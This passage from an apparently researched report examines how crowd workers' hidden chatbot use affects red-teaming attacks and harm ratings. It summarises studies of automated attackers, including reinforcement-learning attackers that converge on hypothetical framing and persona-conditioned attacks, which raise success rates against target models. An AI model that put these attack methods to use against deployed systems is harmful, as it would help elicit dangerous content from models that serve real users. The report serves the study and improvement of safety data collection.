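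All 11 participants edited the prompts they got. Participants who made more edits tended to have more successful attacks (*r* = .79, 95 percent confidence interval .35 to .94), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (*r* = −.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded.

The correlations do not establish that a model's suggestions work best after a person improves them. Each edit presumably gave the participant another try at the target model, and participants who spent the session writing personas had less time to try anything on it. The sample was tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts. Deng and colleagues describe the correlations as hypotheses for a larger study.

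All participants used the tool last, after twenty minutes of practice, so the study can't show whether people did better with it than without it. The researchers also didn't measure how diverse the attacks were. But participants said the tool gave them ideas they would not have had otherwise, even when they had written the persona themselves. Several used a suggestion as the starting point for their own idea. One compared this to brainstorming and felt no need to follow the suggestions closely.

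This describes the experience of individuals, so it can be true even when the attacks are homogenized. If a tool gives twenty workers the same unfamiliar idea, each of them will find it new, but the buyer will get it twenty times.

One participant also thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded as if they were written by outsiders describing a group, not by members of it. That would be a drawback for a buyer who wants to know how a target model treats real users from that group.

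Participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when a persona was written as "I" than when it was about someone else. One said that writing in the first person felt too close. Some crowd workers might likewise use a chatbot to distance themselves from unpleasant material, and not only to save time.

### Attacks written entirely by models

Automated attackers give indirect evidence about assisted workers, because they show what a model produces when nobody selects or edits its output. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a DeepMind language model to write questions that might provoke offensive replies from a chatbot based on the same model. The first prompt simply asked for questions to ask someone. The model wrote 500,000 questions, and a classifier judged 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies offensive.

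The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The reward was higher when the reply was more offensive, with a penalty for drifting from the attacker's earlier style. With the strongest penalty they tried, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as successful as those crowd workers had written for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. With the weakest, more than 40 percent of its questions succeeded, but they were mostly of one type, and 78 percent contained the word "invisible."

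The comparison was somewhat unfair to the crowd workers, who had written their questions for Facebook's chatbots and never saw DeepMind's. Their questions also opened longer conversations, and some workers may have planned to become more provocative later. Perez and colleagues measured variety mainly by word overlap, although other measures gave similar results.

People and models also seemed to find different failures. About 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the questions from the attack models trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues therefore see the two approaches as complementary. If they are right, a buyer who already has automated attacks gains more from adding human ones than from adding more automated attacks that workers submit as their own.

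Current models can match people on some tasks without special training. *GPT-Red* (2026) took tasks from the hidden-instruction contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied and replaced the human attacks with ones written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without access to the target model, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the human contestants did on average. This is probably the closest figure we have to the success rate of a worker who simply pastes in a chatbot's answer. GPT-Red, a model trained specifically for red teaming, did substantially better than both GPT-5.5 and the contestants.

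### How training for success narrows attacks

In November 2026, Tava published the two studies mentioned above. In both, an attacking model and a small target model, called the defender, usually trained against each other. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. A classifier judged each attack, which earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

The training method compares each attack with the other 15 for the same goal. An attack with reward *r* gets the score

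(*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the successes and less likely to write text like the failures. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the scores are zero and that goal contributes nothing to the training. The scoring does not reward attacks for being different from one another.

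The first study had three training runs. After twelve rounds, each with two attacker updates and one defender update, the attacks had lost 37 to 39 percent of their original spread. The share of the 26 test goals whose first attack succeeded rose from 4 percent or less to between 58 and 85 percent. Hypothetical framing accounted for 14 percent of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63 percent in the last three.

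In two runs, the spread rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a short test could have suggested that training increases diversity. The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the spread fell by 28 to 32 percent. The decision to stop after twelve rounds was made partway through training, when the results were already visible, which could make them look more certain than they are.

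The second study looked for the point where narrowing begins. One possible explanation for narrowing was that the defender learns to block most tricks, leaving the attacker only a few. To test this, Tava ran one version with a fixed defender. Its attacks narrowed sooner, losing 50 percent of their spread after twelve attacker updates, compared with 11 percent when the defender also learned. After 24 updates the losses were similar, at 48 and 45 percent. A learning defender therefore seems to delay narrowing and isn't needed to cause it.

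The range of attacks appears to start narrowing between the classifier's verdict and the attacker's next update. In all 72 updates from the first study, even the earliest one, successful attacks were more similar to one another than the full set of valid attacks were. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others. Learning only from successes therefore pushes the attacker toward a part of the range that was narrow from the start. By the end, over 80 percent of the attacks in two of the three versions began with the same four words.

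Tava ran each version only once and didn't try changing the reward, so this explanation remains unproven. The classifier was also the only judge, and the successful attacks may have shared some feature that made it more likely to count them as successes.

The early difference between successful attacks and the rest may also matter for human crowds. If successful human attacks are also more alike than failed ones, a buyer who keeps only the successes will have a less varied collection than the workers wrote, even if none of them used a model. Paying only for success could then lead workers to concentrate on the same few tricks, as the contestants who reused working attacks did.

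Trained attackers can become repetitive, but *GPT-Red* reports strong diversity in its model's attacks, even between attempts at the same task. The model trained against several models in several settings, which may have helped, since a trick that works on one target can fail on another. But the judgment of diversity came from reading the attacks, and a reader can mistake varied wording for varied strategy.

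### Why a worker with a chatbot may behave differently

The narrowing that Tava measured can't happen during an ordinary job, because a crowd worker's chatbot doesn't change its weights when an attack succeeds. But the chatbot's output can have limited variety from the start, since most commercial chatbots have been trained on human feedback, which tends to make a model's output less varied.

A worker can still imitate the training process by pasting in an attack that worked and asking for more like it. *AutoRed* (2025) criticizes automated methods that start from existing prompts because the results stay close in meaning to the originals. However, Perez and colleagues showed a model its earlier successes without reducing variety. They put five randomly drawn earlier questions into each request, with successful ones more likely to be chosen, and the new questions succeeded more often and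 were about as varied as before. A worker in a hurry would probably keep using the same favorite instead of drawing a new set each time.

People also choose what to submit, and can reject a dull suggestion, combine two ideas or add something from their own lives. The Redwood contractors and researchers produced different attacks with the same tool. How much crowd workers do this probably depends on how they are paid. Deng and colleagues' participants were professionals in a supervised session, while a worker paid a fixed fee per conversation has good reason to paste in the first usable answer.

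Tava's spread describes how varied one model's attacks on one goal are, but a buyer also needs to know whether fifty workers who consult the same chatbot will send in the same attacks. The automated studies don't measure this. In a trial where crowd workers wrote summaries rather than attacks, model-written summaries were more alike than human ones. Attacks may not follow the same pattern, because they don't have to stick to a source as summaries do.

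### What a shared model could do to coverage

An invented example shows how much a buyer could lose. Suppose 50 attack families could work against a target model, all equally important, and the buyer receives 200 attacks. If an attack falls into family *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and each attack is independent of the others, the expected number of families that *N* attacks cover is the sum over all families of

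1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*.

If human workers spread their attacks evenly across the 50 families, every *p*ᵢ is 0.02. Their 200 attacks then cover 50 × (1 − 0.98^200), or about 49 families.

Suppose a chatbot puts 90 percent of its attacks into five families and spreads the rest evenly over the other 45, so that each of those 45 gets only 0.22 percent. The first five are practically certain to appear, so if the chatbot writes all 200 attacks, they cover 5 + 45 × (1 − 0.9978^200), or about 21 families. About 27 human-written attacks spread evenly over all 50 families would cover as many.

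| Share of the 200 attacks that the chatbot wrote | Families covered, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Half | 45 |
| Four fifths | 36 |
| All | 21 |

Replacing the first half of the human attacks with the chatbot's reduces coverage only slightly, because the 100 remaining human attacks already cover about 43 families. The chatbot's 100 attacks add only about two more, while another 100 human attacks would add nearly six. Mixing the two kinds of attack isn't necessarily bad practice, and one practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed does so deliberately when building datasets. If buyers know the proportions, they can decide whether the extra attacks are worth paying for.

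The example overstates the variety of people's attacks, since the templates in Anthropic's 2022 collection show that workers have favorites too. If human workers put 70 percent of their attacks into five families, they would cover about 38 of the 50 families. The example may also understate the variety of chatbots' attacks, since nobody has measured how a current chatbot distributes its attacks over all the families that could work.

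The design effect applies here too. If the results of any two attacks from the same model have a correlation of 0.05 (another invented figure), 400 such attacks count as only about 19 independent ones.

### Different models and assigned themes

The loss in this example comes from everyone using a chatbot with the same five favorites. If the buyer divided the 200 attacks equally among four chatbots that each had five favorites and shared none, the attacks would cover about 31 families instead of 21, although no person wrote any of them. Real chatbots probably share some favorites, so the gain would be smaller.

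Varied instructions can help too. Deng and colleagues also tested personas in a fully automated system against six target models. Without personas, 15.3 percent of its attacks succeeded, and their diversity score, based on word overlap, was 0.592. When the system always wrote as the same historical revisionist, the success rate rose to 25.7 percent and diversity fell to 0.580. When it generated a new expert persona to suit each prompt, the success rate was 22.3 percent and diversity was 0.632. New personas based on everyday users gave the most diverse attacks, at 0.670, but hardly raised the success rate.

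Giving every worker the same good persona could therefore make attacks more effective but also more alike, while giving each worker a different one could improve both success and variety. However, personas also change vocabulary, so a yoga teacher and a political strategist will use different words even when they rely on the same trick. Their attacks will then look diverse if diversity is measured by word overlap.

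Other automated systems have had similar results. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026) combines assigned personas with assigned strategies, and reports higher success and more varied prompts than earlier methods with several attacking models. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One built instructions for an attacking model out of harmful requests and tactics that crowds had written. Combining these at random produces varied attacks, but many fail. The researchers trained their system to choose combinations for both success and variety, and it beat random selection on both.

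The model in Zymet and colleagues' system can only recombine tactics that people have contributed. If the next crowd gets its tactics from a chatbot, the system will have fewer new ones to work with. Assigning themes to workers, as *STAR* did, has the same limit, because it can spread attacks across the families that the buyer already knows about but can't include a family that nobody has thought of.

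Buyers can assign different models only to workers who admit to using one. Workers who hide their use will choose their own model, and many will probably choose ChatGPT, which most of the Prolific workers that Sehgal and colleagues surveyed already used every week.

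## Experiments on rating harm with a model's help

Anyone who doubts that an attack works can rerun it on the target model. Buyers can also check some harm ratings, for instance by asking a chemist whether a set of instructions would work. But when a buyer wants to know what people consider harmful, the raters' opinions are the only evidence.

A buyer may want to know how these opinions differ between people. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than members did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of posts that raters had sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. About 43 percent of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful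 or merely offensive, which depends largely on the rater's values. If all the raters had asked the same chatbot, much of this disagreement could have disappeared.

None of the experiments in this section observed red teamers. Most participants rated posts, conversations or AI answers with suggestions that the researchers openly provided. Crowd workers who secretly consult a chatbot might follow its advice more closely because they sought it out.

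### Raters who see a model's answer first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much a model's suggestions influence people on an interpretive task. They recruited 410 workers through Prolific to choose themes for excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York, with 20 possible themes and five workers per excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's choices as a plain list, as a list labeled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

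Without suggestions, only 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked were chosen by a majority of workers. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the display. The share chosen by all five workers rose from 8 percent to between 28 and 38 percent. Labeling the list as coming from AI did not prevent these increases.

Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the increase. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who didn't.

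Suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Without help, workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, but with GPT-4's list they found 19. The labels made with the list therefore don't show what workers would have chosen by themselves. They aren't necessarily worse, because workers without help may have overlooked themes that GPT-4 identified.

In a smaller test on hate speech, *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) concluded that a model's hints had hardly influenced raters. Their kappa was 0.59 when they judged combinations of images and text with hints, and 0.57 when the same raters then labeled 500 new items without hints. However, the two sets of items were different, and the raters had already worked with the hints by the time they labeled the second set. The hints also described the image and the text separately, which gave raters less of a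 final answer to copy. Kappa measures whether raters agree with one another, so it can't show whether they moved toward the model.

### Suggestions on questions with a known answer

If researchers know the right answer, they can measure whether a model's suggestions help or mislead raters. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 Mechanical Turk workers to act as content moderators and judge 30 posts. They randomly assigned the workers to see no explanation, only the name of the group a post targeted, a full explanation by GPT-3.5, or one written by experts. On subtly toxic posts, GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and the experts' raised it by 7.2. Both added four to five seconds to the median time per post.

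GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation that wrongly called one toxic post harmless. Only 40 percent of the workers who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55 percent of those who saw none. On another post, a stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation raised the share of correct answers from 40 to 60 percent. These results come from two posts and an old model, but they show that a model's explanations can make raters either more or less accurate.

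*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study, found both effects with newer models. In it, 416 Prolific workers answered 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. Some workers had no help. Some chose among up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, shown in random order with a short reason for each. Others worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in. The researchers took the most common answer among three workers.

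| | No help | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% correct | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Dangerous agent plans recognized | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters with help did better on questions the model got right and much worse on those it got wrong. A buyer who already has the model's answers mainly needs people for the questions it gets wrong. Shi and colleagues didn't treat the comparison as causal, and differences between the groups of workers may explain part of the gap. The suggestions also sometimes differed from the answers the models gave when tested alone.

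Raters often missed a correct answer even when it was on the screen. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11 percent of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a set of questions about lying, and 16 percent on a set about emotional conversations. The raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Whatever led Sonnet to rank a wrong answer first may also have made that answer convincing to the raters.

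In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters relied too much on a model when it showed its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Search results alone neither misled nor helped them, possibly because they ignored the results. A worker who asks a chatbot whether a reply is harmful will usually get a verdict with reasons, which is similar to the help that raters relied on too much.

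In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have done without them. Workers who choose to use a chatbot probably like AI more than average, so they may be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

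Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. A rater who must explain any disagreement with a chatbot has a similar reason to accept its answer. The type of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those they had to understand the rules for which figures counted to catch. Mistakes about harm are usually more like the second kind.

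### How copying changes agreement

Raters who follow the same suggestions will agree more often, and Beck and colleagues warn that this can make data look better than it is. Suppose two people label replies as harmful or not. Without suggestions, they agree with each other on 80 percent of replies, and each agrees with a model on 75 percent. Each person and the model label half the replies harmful, so chance agreement is 50 percent and the two people's kappa is 0.60.

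Now each person copies the model's answer on a share *c* of the replies, chosen independently. When both copy, they always agree. When only one copies, they agree as often as a person agrees with the model, and when neither copies, they agree as before. Their overall agreement is therefore

*c*² + 2*c*(1 − *c*) × 0.75 + (1 − *c*)² × 0.80.

| Share of ratings copied | Agreement | Kappa | Human judgments in 200 ratings |
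|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.60 | 200 |
| One third | 80% | 0.60 | 133 |
| Half | 82.5% | 0.65 | 100 |
| Four fifths | 91% | 0.82 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

When four fifths of the ratings are copied from the model, kappa rises from a middling 0.60 to an excellent 0.82, even though the buyer has lost those human judgments. When one third are copied, kappa does not change, because the extra agreement when both workers copy offsets the lost agreement when only one does. Below one third, agreement falls slightly. A buyer who watches for suspiciously high agreement would therefore miss a lot of copying.

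The point at which agreement among raters starts to rise depends on the invented figures. If people agreed with the model as often as with each other, any copying would raise agreement. Real raters may also copy mostly on difficult replies, where they would otherwise disagree, and agreement would then start to rise with less copying. Agreement was low in Anthropic's 2022 red-team data, so it had plenty of room to rise. Some payment schemes try to discount agreement that comes from copying.

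### Whether a model can pass for a human rater

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether replacing one person with a model would change a group's agreement. They measured agreement among a group of human raters with Krippendorff's alpha, then measured it again with GPT-4o mini's answers replacing each person's in turn. The model passed if the average change was reliably smaller than a margin based on how much agreement differed between two separate groups of people.

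GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings. Alpha was 0.199 for a group of 19 people and the same, on average, with the model in one person's place (*p* = 0.004). The model failed on judging whether political statements were true, although alpha changed only from 0.098 to 0.100 in a group of 43 (*p* = 0.155). The researchers couldn't establish that this change was small enough, partly because their margin varied a lot between repetitions, so the failure doesn't mean that the model stood out.

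The test is weak evidence about harm ratings because neither dataset contains any. The people also agreed so little that replacing one of the 43 with random answers only lowered alpha to 0.090. The model's answers were more informative, because it avoided "true" and "false" and mostly stayed near the middle of the scale. A buyer could look for this pattern in harm ratings, although a cautious person might answer the same way. He and colleagues also replaced only one rater at a time, so their results don't show what happens when a third of a crowd copies answers from the same model.

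### Harm classifiers trained on copied ratings

Many buyers use harm ratings to train a classifier. If most of the ratings come from one model, the classifier learns to imitate that model, including its mistakes.

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 judged 1,000 chatbot replies, of which experts considered 650 toxic. All three models missed the same 14.2 percent of the toxic replies, or about 92. These models are long out of date, and newer ones may miss fewer, but the result shows that raters who consult different chatbots can still miss the same toxic replies. A classifier trained on those ratings would learn to label such replies harmless.

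Testing the classifier on ratings from the same crowd would hide the problem. In the example above, a classifier that perfectly imitates the model agrees with people's own judgments 75 percent of the time. If four fifths of the test ratings are copied from the model, the buyer would measure the classifier's accuracy as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 95 percent, instead of 75 percent.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of inflation directly, though they studied labels for themes in conversations, not harm. They scored GPT-4's labels using F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels and is 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against those of workers who had no help and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Another model, Llama, scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided workers, so testing a classifier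 against a different model's labels can also inflate its score. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a model used as a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on the output of a model related to the judge.

Evidence from classifiers trained on model labels is mixed. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) trained classifiers on Claude's labels for Bengali social media posts and tested them on both Claude's labels and human ones. The classifiers generally did worse on the human labels, though for two kinds of label their accuracy was higher on the human ones. For hateful posts, several classifiers matched about 93 percent of the human labels but had an average F1 of only 0.48. A program that labeled every post harmless would get almost the same scores. The low F1 may be due as much to the rarity of hateful posts as to Claude's labels.

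Human labels can also be biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that widely used hate speech datasets associated African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. People were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the raters and how the task was presented to them.

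### An experiment with hate speech on TikTok

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that detect hostility toward immigrants in German comments on TikTok. To avoid circular testing, they tested the classifiers on comments that at least three people had rated. Prolific workers provided 3,800 training labels for $316. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled almost 26,000 comments for $28, and the researchers used almost 25,000 of these for training.

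The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each set. Three did better with GPT-5.2's labels, and the largest gain was from 0.73 to 0.77 on an F1 score that gives equal weight to hostile and non-hostile comments. The fourth fell from 0.74 to 0.72. With only 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, three classifiers did about as well as with human labels and one did better. So model labels didn't noticeably damage the classifiers, and their low price let the researchers use more of them.

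But GPT-5.2 needed the right instructions. When it was asked in a single question whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it labeled 30 percent of comments hostile. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. The share fell to 22 percent, about the same as when people rated the comments. A crowd worker who pastes in a comment and asks "Is this hateful?" may therefore get worse ratings than the buyer could get from the same model.

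Two problems remained even with the better instructions. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and every other model setup the researchers tried did much the same. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more often confident when they were wrong. They were more than 90 percent confident in 11 to 30 percent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels. A company that sends only uncertain cases to people would therefore miss more errors with classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

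### Repeated training on model output

Errors could also build up over time if a developer trains a chatbot on ratings copied from an earlier chatbot and other workers then copy from the new one. The best-known research on such loops concerns ordinary text and images, not safety data. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on text from earlier versions. The models got worse with each generation and lost rare kinds of content first, which the researchers called model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

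Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that collapse happens because researchers replace the human data. When the team kept the human data and added each generation's output to it, the errors stopped growing. For example, suppose 2 percent of ratings concern a rare harm, and each generation of the model is trained on 100 ratings produced by the last. The chance that none of the 100 concerns that harm is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, and a model trained without such ratings can't pass them on to the next generation. If the buyer keeps a few human examples of the harm in every training set, it can't disappear this way.

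But this remedy requires the buyer to know which ratings came from people. If a buyer sets aside 1,000 ratings as human and workers copied 300 of them from a chatbot, the set-aside ratings are contaminated too. The risk of model collapse comes from repeatedly training on copied ratings without enough fresh human judgment. A single round isn't model collapse, and the TikTok experiment suggests that it can even work well.

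### Model ratings with human checks

On some rating tasks, models do at least as well as crowd workers. Hakimi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched trained raters' labels more often than crowd workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three researchers and a model judged 100 messages from the streaming site Twitch. The model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. On the type of toxicity, average agreement (kappa) was 0.42 between the model and the researchers and 0.32 among the researchers, but this covered only the 50 toxic messages, so the difference could be due to chance.

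If a model rates harm well, buyers have little reason to pay crowd workers to copy its ratings. In the TikTok study, a human label cost about 8 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. A buyer who uses the model directly can also choose the instructions and record which model produced each rating. Recording the model matters because models also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it compared gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 percent of the examples in BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot replies.

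Human ratings are still useful for checking the model. Shi and colleagues found that on 12.7 percent of all questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other, so adding people could improve results more than adding a second model. But the researchers struggled to tell when to trust people. They tried 260 ways of combining human and model answers, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using whichever source was better overall.

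Human ratings can also protect buyers from false conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science rating tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. When there was no real effect, as few as 100 human ratings alone produced false findings about 10 percent of the time, while simply mixing human and model ratings produced them 30 to 40 percent of the time. A buyer who wants to know whether a target model is ruder to one group than another could therefore get a more trustworthy answer from a small sample rated only by people.

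In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a model labels every discussion, a second program predicts which labels are wrong, and people make the final decision on those. This saves a lot of human work, but nobody reviews mistakes that the second program misses. A buyer could find some of them by also having people review a random sample of the remaining labels.

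Reviewers should ideally judge a case before they see the model's answer. *CourtGuard* (2026) used a model to look for errors in existing safety datasets and changed 14 to 15 percent of the labels in BeaverTails and ToxicChat. A label was changed only if three human auditors all agreed with the model's reasoning. This check was less strict than three independent reviews, because all three auditors were judging the same argument from the same model. The audit also concentrated on content that the model labeled harmful and the dataset did not, so it was unlikely to find harm that both had missed.

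## Trials of bans, technical obstacles and other quality controls

A buyer who wants unaided human work can forbid language models, make them harder to use, or monitor workers for signs of using them. Researchers have tested these measures on people writing summaries, captions and survey answers, not attacks. Red-teaming organizers have other controls, such as assigned topics and separate raters, which they designed mainly to deal with repetition and unreliable ratings. They haven't measured whether these controls reduce undisclosed model use.

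### The 2023 trial of requests and obstacles

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies on Prolific in July 2023 (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Workers summarized medical abstracts, as in the Mechanical Turk study from the month before. In the first study, the researchers recruited 168 people and told them nothing about AI. They estimated model use from a classifier's scores and got 33 to 35 percent, depending on how they converted the scores.

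For the second study, the researchers randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some workers got no request about AI. Others got an indirect one, which asked for "human generated responses" in their own words. The direct request told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and added that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Each of these groups saw the abstract as ordinary text, saw it as an image, or worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The classifier gave these estimates of model use:

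| | No obstacle | Text as image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Model use was lowest when the direct request came with an obstacle. Averaged across the table, the image lowered estimated use by 7.6 percentage points, the paste block by 7.0 and the direct request by 5.8. The indirect request lowered it by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

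The direct request reduced the AI use that workers admitted much more than the use that the classifier estimated. Among workers who faced no obstacle, it cut the share who said they had used AI from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. Workers who had just read a ban may have been more reluctant to admit breaking it, although the researchers promised to pay them regardless of their answer. The researchers also looked for two strong signs of model use: blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text, and finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type. Of the 31 workers with one of these signs, only 11 admitted using a model.

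Prolific's advice page for researchers, *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, still relies on this trial. It recommends banning AI and explaining why, and reports that such instructions cut AI use from 10.9 to 7.1 percent. Those figures count only workers with the two strong signs, and with about 80 people per group, the difference could be chance. The request in the trial also warned of monitoring, which Prolific's suggested wording does not mention. Prolific also says that combining the image with the paste block nearly halved model use, but no group in the trial had both; the reduction came from combining an obstacle with the direct request.

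Veselovsky and colleagues also measured how similar summaries of the same abstract were, using the longest sequence of words that two summaries shared in the same order. Similarity was 45.6 percent for summaries that the classifier labeled as model-written and 27.1 percent for those it labeled as human. The model-written summaries were more informative, however, keeping 40.1 percent of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2 percent for the human ones.

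The direct request also seems to have made human summaries worse. It reduced keyword retention by 6.2 percent among summaries labeled human. The later journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, suggests that workers who had read the ban became hesitant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Honest red teamers might react similarly, for instance by not quoting a news story because pasted text looks suspicious.

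### How the obstacles have aged

Blocking copy and paste removes one of the best ways to detect model use, which is to check whether the worker pasted text. In the first study, the classifier labeled 55 percent of summaries as synthetic when the worker had pasted text and only 9 percent when the worker hadn't. Blocking also distorts the measurement of its own effect. Among workers who weren't asked to avoid language models, it cut the share with strong signs of model use from 10.9 to 1.2 percent, but one of those signs was pasted blank lines, which can't appear when pasting is blocked. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, a paste block also lowered the quality of the answers.

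Obstacles work by making a chatbot less convenient. According to the journal version, workers who admitted using a model finished in 21.9 percent less time than the others, but the time saving was no longer statistically significant where the researchers had put up an obstacle. The inconvenience is smaller for short texts. A worker typing 40 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to retype a 100-word summary, 45 seconds to retype a 30-word attack, and only one click to copy a harm rating.

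Showing text as an image became less useful within months. In September 2023, OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to read images, so workers could upload a screenshot instead of retyping the text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* notes that people can also share their screen with a model. It describes stronger obstacles, such as spoken answers, webcam recordings and supervised video calls, which cost more and are more intrusive for workers.

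Even the simple obstacles burden honest workers. If a task pays £2 and takes 12 minutes, a worker earns £10 an hour. If typing out notes they would otherwise paste adds three minutes, their pay falls to £8 an hour. Screen readers, which read text aloud to people who can't see it well, often can't read text in an image. This matters in red teaming because about one in eight of *STAR*'s participants reported a disability affecting their vision.

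### Pledges and warnings

Rilla and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, asking participants to confirm before they start that all their answers will be their own. They warn that such a pledge may make AI use seem common, which could discourage people who want to take part in a fair, human-only study.

The evidence on pledges comes from studies of other kinds of dishonesty. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people on Prolific, who played a game in which they could gain by evading taxes. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In a 2015 study of cheating in online exams and on Mechanical Turk, Thies and co-authors found that honor codes had only a small effect. The wording of a pledge therefore seems to matter, but an oath that reduces tax evasion might not deter a worker who sees nothing dishonest in asking a chatbot for help.

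Warning workers that AI-written work will be rejected may reduce AI use more than a ban alone. CloudResearch gave the same survey to three groups on Connect, its survey platform. It gave the first group no instruction about AI, banned the second from using it, and warned the third that it would reject AI-written work. Jaffe reports in *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* that the ban reduced AI use somewhat and the warning reduced it most, to 1 person in 100. With a group that small, the true rate could be about 5 percent, even if the detectors missed nobody. The company admits that its detectors aren't foolproof, and it has an interest in showing that its participants follow instructions. The article doesn't give figures for the other two groups, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

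Two registered trials could provide better evidence. In January 2026, Buschmann planned to have about 450 people write an ending to a short story. Each person would be told that AI was allowed, told that it was forbidden, or told nothing about it. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song are recruiting about 3,000 people on Prolific for *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (2026). They vary the base pay, the bonus, the use of technical obstacles, and whether participants face a moral appeal and a fine for using AI. The tasks include data labeling, which is closer to harm rating than writing summaries is. The registry lists no results for either trial, and the larger one is due to run until the end of 2026.

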